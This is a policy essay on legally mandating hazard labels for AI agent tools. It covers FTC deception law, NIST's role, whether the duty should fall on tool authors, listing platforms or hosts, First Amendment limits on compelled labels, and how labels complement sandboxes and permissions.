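In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A company that marks a deletion tool as read-only could violate it, because the claim is false and matters to the user. But the law doesn't require labels, and a company that leaves the field empty has usually claimed nothing, so the law alone gives cautious authors a reason to leave it empty. A directory that makes every author choose true or false removes that option and gives the FTC a statement it can test.

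The FTC usually cannot fine a company until it has broken an existing FTC order, as the TRUSTe case showed. The agency is also small and brings few cases compared with the number of servers available.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, cannot compel private companies to follow its guidance. But that guidance often becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a buyer's contract refers to it. NIST began an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026, and the early work covered securing agents and establishing their identity and permissions, not hazard labels for tools. NIST would be well placed to write common definitions for the labels because it does not run a tool directory and so has no interest in getting more tools listed.

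### Who should have the duty?

A duty to label tools can apply to a tool's author, the platform that lists it, or the host. Three cases show how each option would work: an anonymous hobbyist who gives away a mail server, a bank whose tool pays bills, and a foreign company that runs a remote server.

| Case | Duty on the author | Duty on the listing platform | Duty on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous hobbyist | Authorities can't find the author | Users can install the server from elsewhere | The host asks before it runs an unlabeled tool |
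| Bank | Works well, since the bank is easy to find and has much to lose | The main directories don't normally list tools that move money | The host asks before payments |
| Foreign company | Authorities may be unable to collect a fine | Works if the company wants a listing | The host can ask or refuse, but can't see the remote code |

The host's duty has some effect in all three cases. It is also the easiest to supervise, because there are far fewer hosts than servers. In a few weeks, a regulator could test the default settings of all the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined.

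The law should require hosts to treat an unlabeled tool as dangerous and to ignore a "safe" label until somebody accountable has checked it. Tool authors should remain responsible for the accuracy of their labels, since only they know what the code is meant to do, and commercial authors should have to supply a label. Platforms should check the labels on tools they list. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already divides responsibility in a similar way by requiring importers and distributors to check that a manufacturer's product meets the requirements.

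The duty should fall on companies that provide a finished agent to the public or their staff. Some hosts are programming libraries, whose authors may not know what others will build with them. Applying the rule to every library would recreate the hobbyist problem for those authors.

A serious drawback of a host duty is that it would give OpenAI and Anthropic more power over competitors, since both make hosts, run directories and offer their own tools. Anthropic promises to use one review process for everyone and not to recommend one connector over another, but rivals have to trust it to keep that promise. Hosts should have to accept a label signed by an independent laboratory, whoever made the tool.

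For the bank, labels alone would be too weak, because even an accurately labeled payment tool needs spending limits. Anthropic already applies a policy of "no dangerous actions by default" to connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance.

### What would a mandate cost small authors?

Setting three fields takes minutes, and a listing in Anthropic's directory is free. Review takes most of the time. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported a fourth rejection of the same app, with a wait of one to two weeks each time. At that rate, four rounds take four to eight weeks. The developer also complained that OpenAI had not identified which annotation was wrong.

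OpenAI has since fixed some of this. The submission portal now shows the problems found with each tool, and authors no longer have to write a justification for each annotation. Dropping the justifications saves honest authors work but leaves reviewers with less to compare against the tool's behavior.

Laws that demand more of developers draw stronger complaints. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who objects that the five years of free updates restart whenever someone buys a particular version of an app. A labeling rule needs no such commitment. If the duty falls on hosts, a hobbyist can still publish a tool without labeling it, and users have to answer more questions. The rule would become a real burden only if hosts refused to run unlabeled tools.

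### Can the US government compel a label?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to censor it. It doesn't restrict private companies, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from requiring hazard labels on tools. If Congress or a state required them, it would have to satisfy the courts that the requirement was constitutional.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court struck down notices that California required of pregnancy clinics, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

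An appeals court has blocked two warning requirements that went further. It stopped San Francisco from requiring that a health warning fill 20% of certain soda advertisements, because a smaller warning might have worked as well. It also barred California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators had not found that it causes cancer.

The label "Can permanently delete messages" would probably pass this lenient test, because anyone can check it and nobody seriously disputes what it means. A compulsory "Danger" label on every web search tool would be easier to challenge. Requiring labels from hobbyists would be harder still to defend, because the test applies to commercial speech and a court might decide that a free program involves none. The government would then need a much stronger justification.

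Placing the legal duty on hosts avoids most of the difficulty. A law that required hosts to ask before deleting a user's files would regulate what a program does, and a tool author who objected to labels could leave them off.

### False reassurance and stale labels

A "Verified" or "read-only" label can also make people less careful, and the TRUSTe seal shows that such a mark can mean little. The best remedy is to show users warnings but not reassurances. If a tool is labeled "read-only", a host can skip asking the user for approval without displaying the label. This does not help if the label is false, so the host still needs a reason to trust it.

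One objection to inspecting tools is that a server's author can change a tool the day after an inspector approves it. OpenAI's daily scan limits the delay in catching such changes to about a day, if they show up in the tool's definition. The EU faces the same question under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a "substantial modification" can trigger new compliance work. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the Commission's July 2026 guidance because it made routine security fixes less likely to cause disproportionate work.

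Tool labels could follow the same principle. Fixing a bug in search_mail would not require a new label, but adding the ability to delete mail would.

### If sandboxes and permissions work, why bother with labels?

MCP's maintainers argue that hard guarantees should come from network controls and sandboxes, and OpenAI warns that annotations do not replace permission checks. For some uses, such controls are enough. If an agent works on a throwaway copy of some code with no network connection, a label on its delete tool adds almost nothing, because the worst the agent can do is ruin that copy.

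However, whoever sets up the barrier needs to know what the tool requires, and a label can supply that information. Without one, the host has to guess, and a wrong guess either breaks the tool or leaves it with more access than it needs. A host can also compare a label with other evidence. According to Model Context Protocol, hints need not be perfectly trustworthy if the program enforcing the rules checks them in this way.

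Permissions are also coarse. Anthropic explains that Claude users authorize a whole server when they connect it, not each tool. Someone who wants delete_mail to clear out newsletters must give the mail server a credential that can delete messages, and search_mail then runs with the same permissions unless the server restricts its own tools. A separate credential for each tool would help, but delete_mail could still delete a contract as well as a newsletter.

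Hard controls work best when the user never wants the dangerous action, and are much weaker when the user sometimes does. A payment limit of $100 stops a $5,000 mistake but allows a $90 payment to the wrong shop. Only asking the user to confirm at the time of payment could catch the $90 mistake, and to do that the host must first identify the tool as one that spends money.
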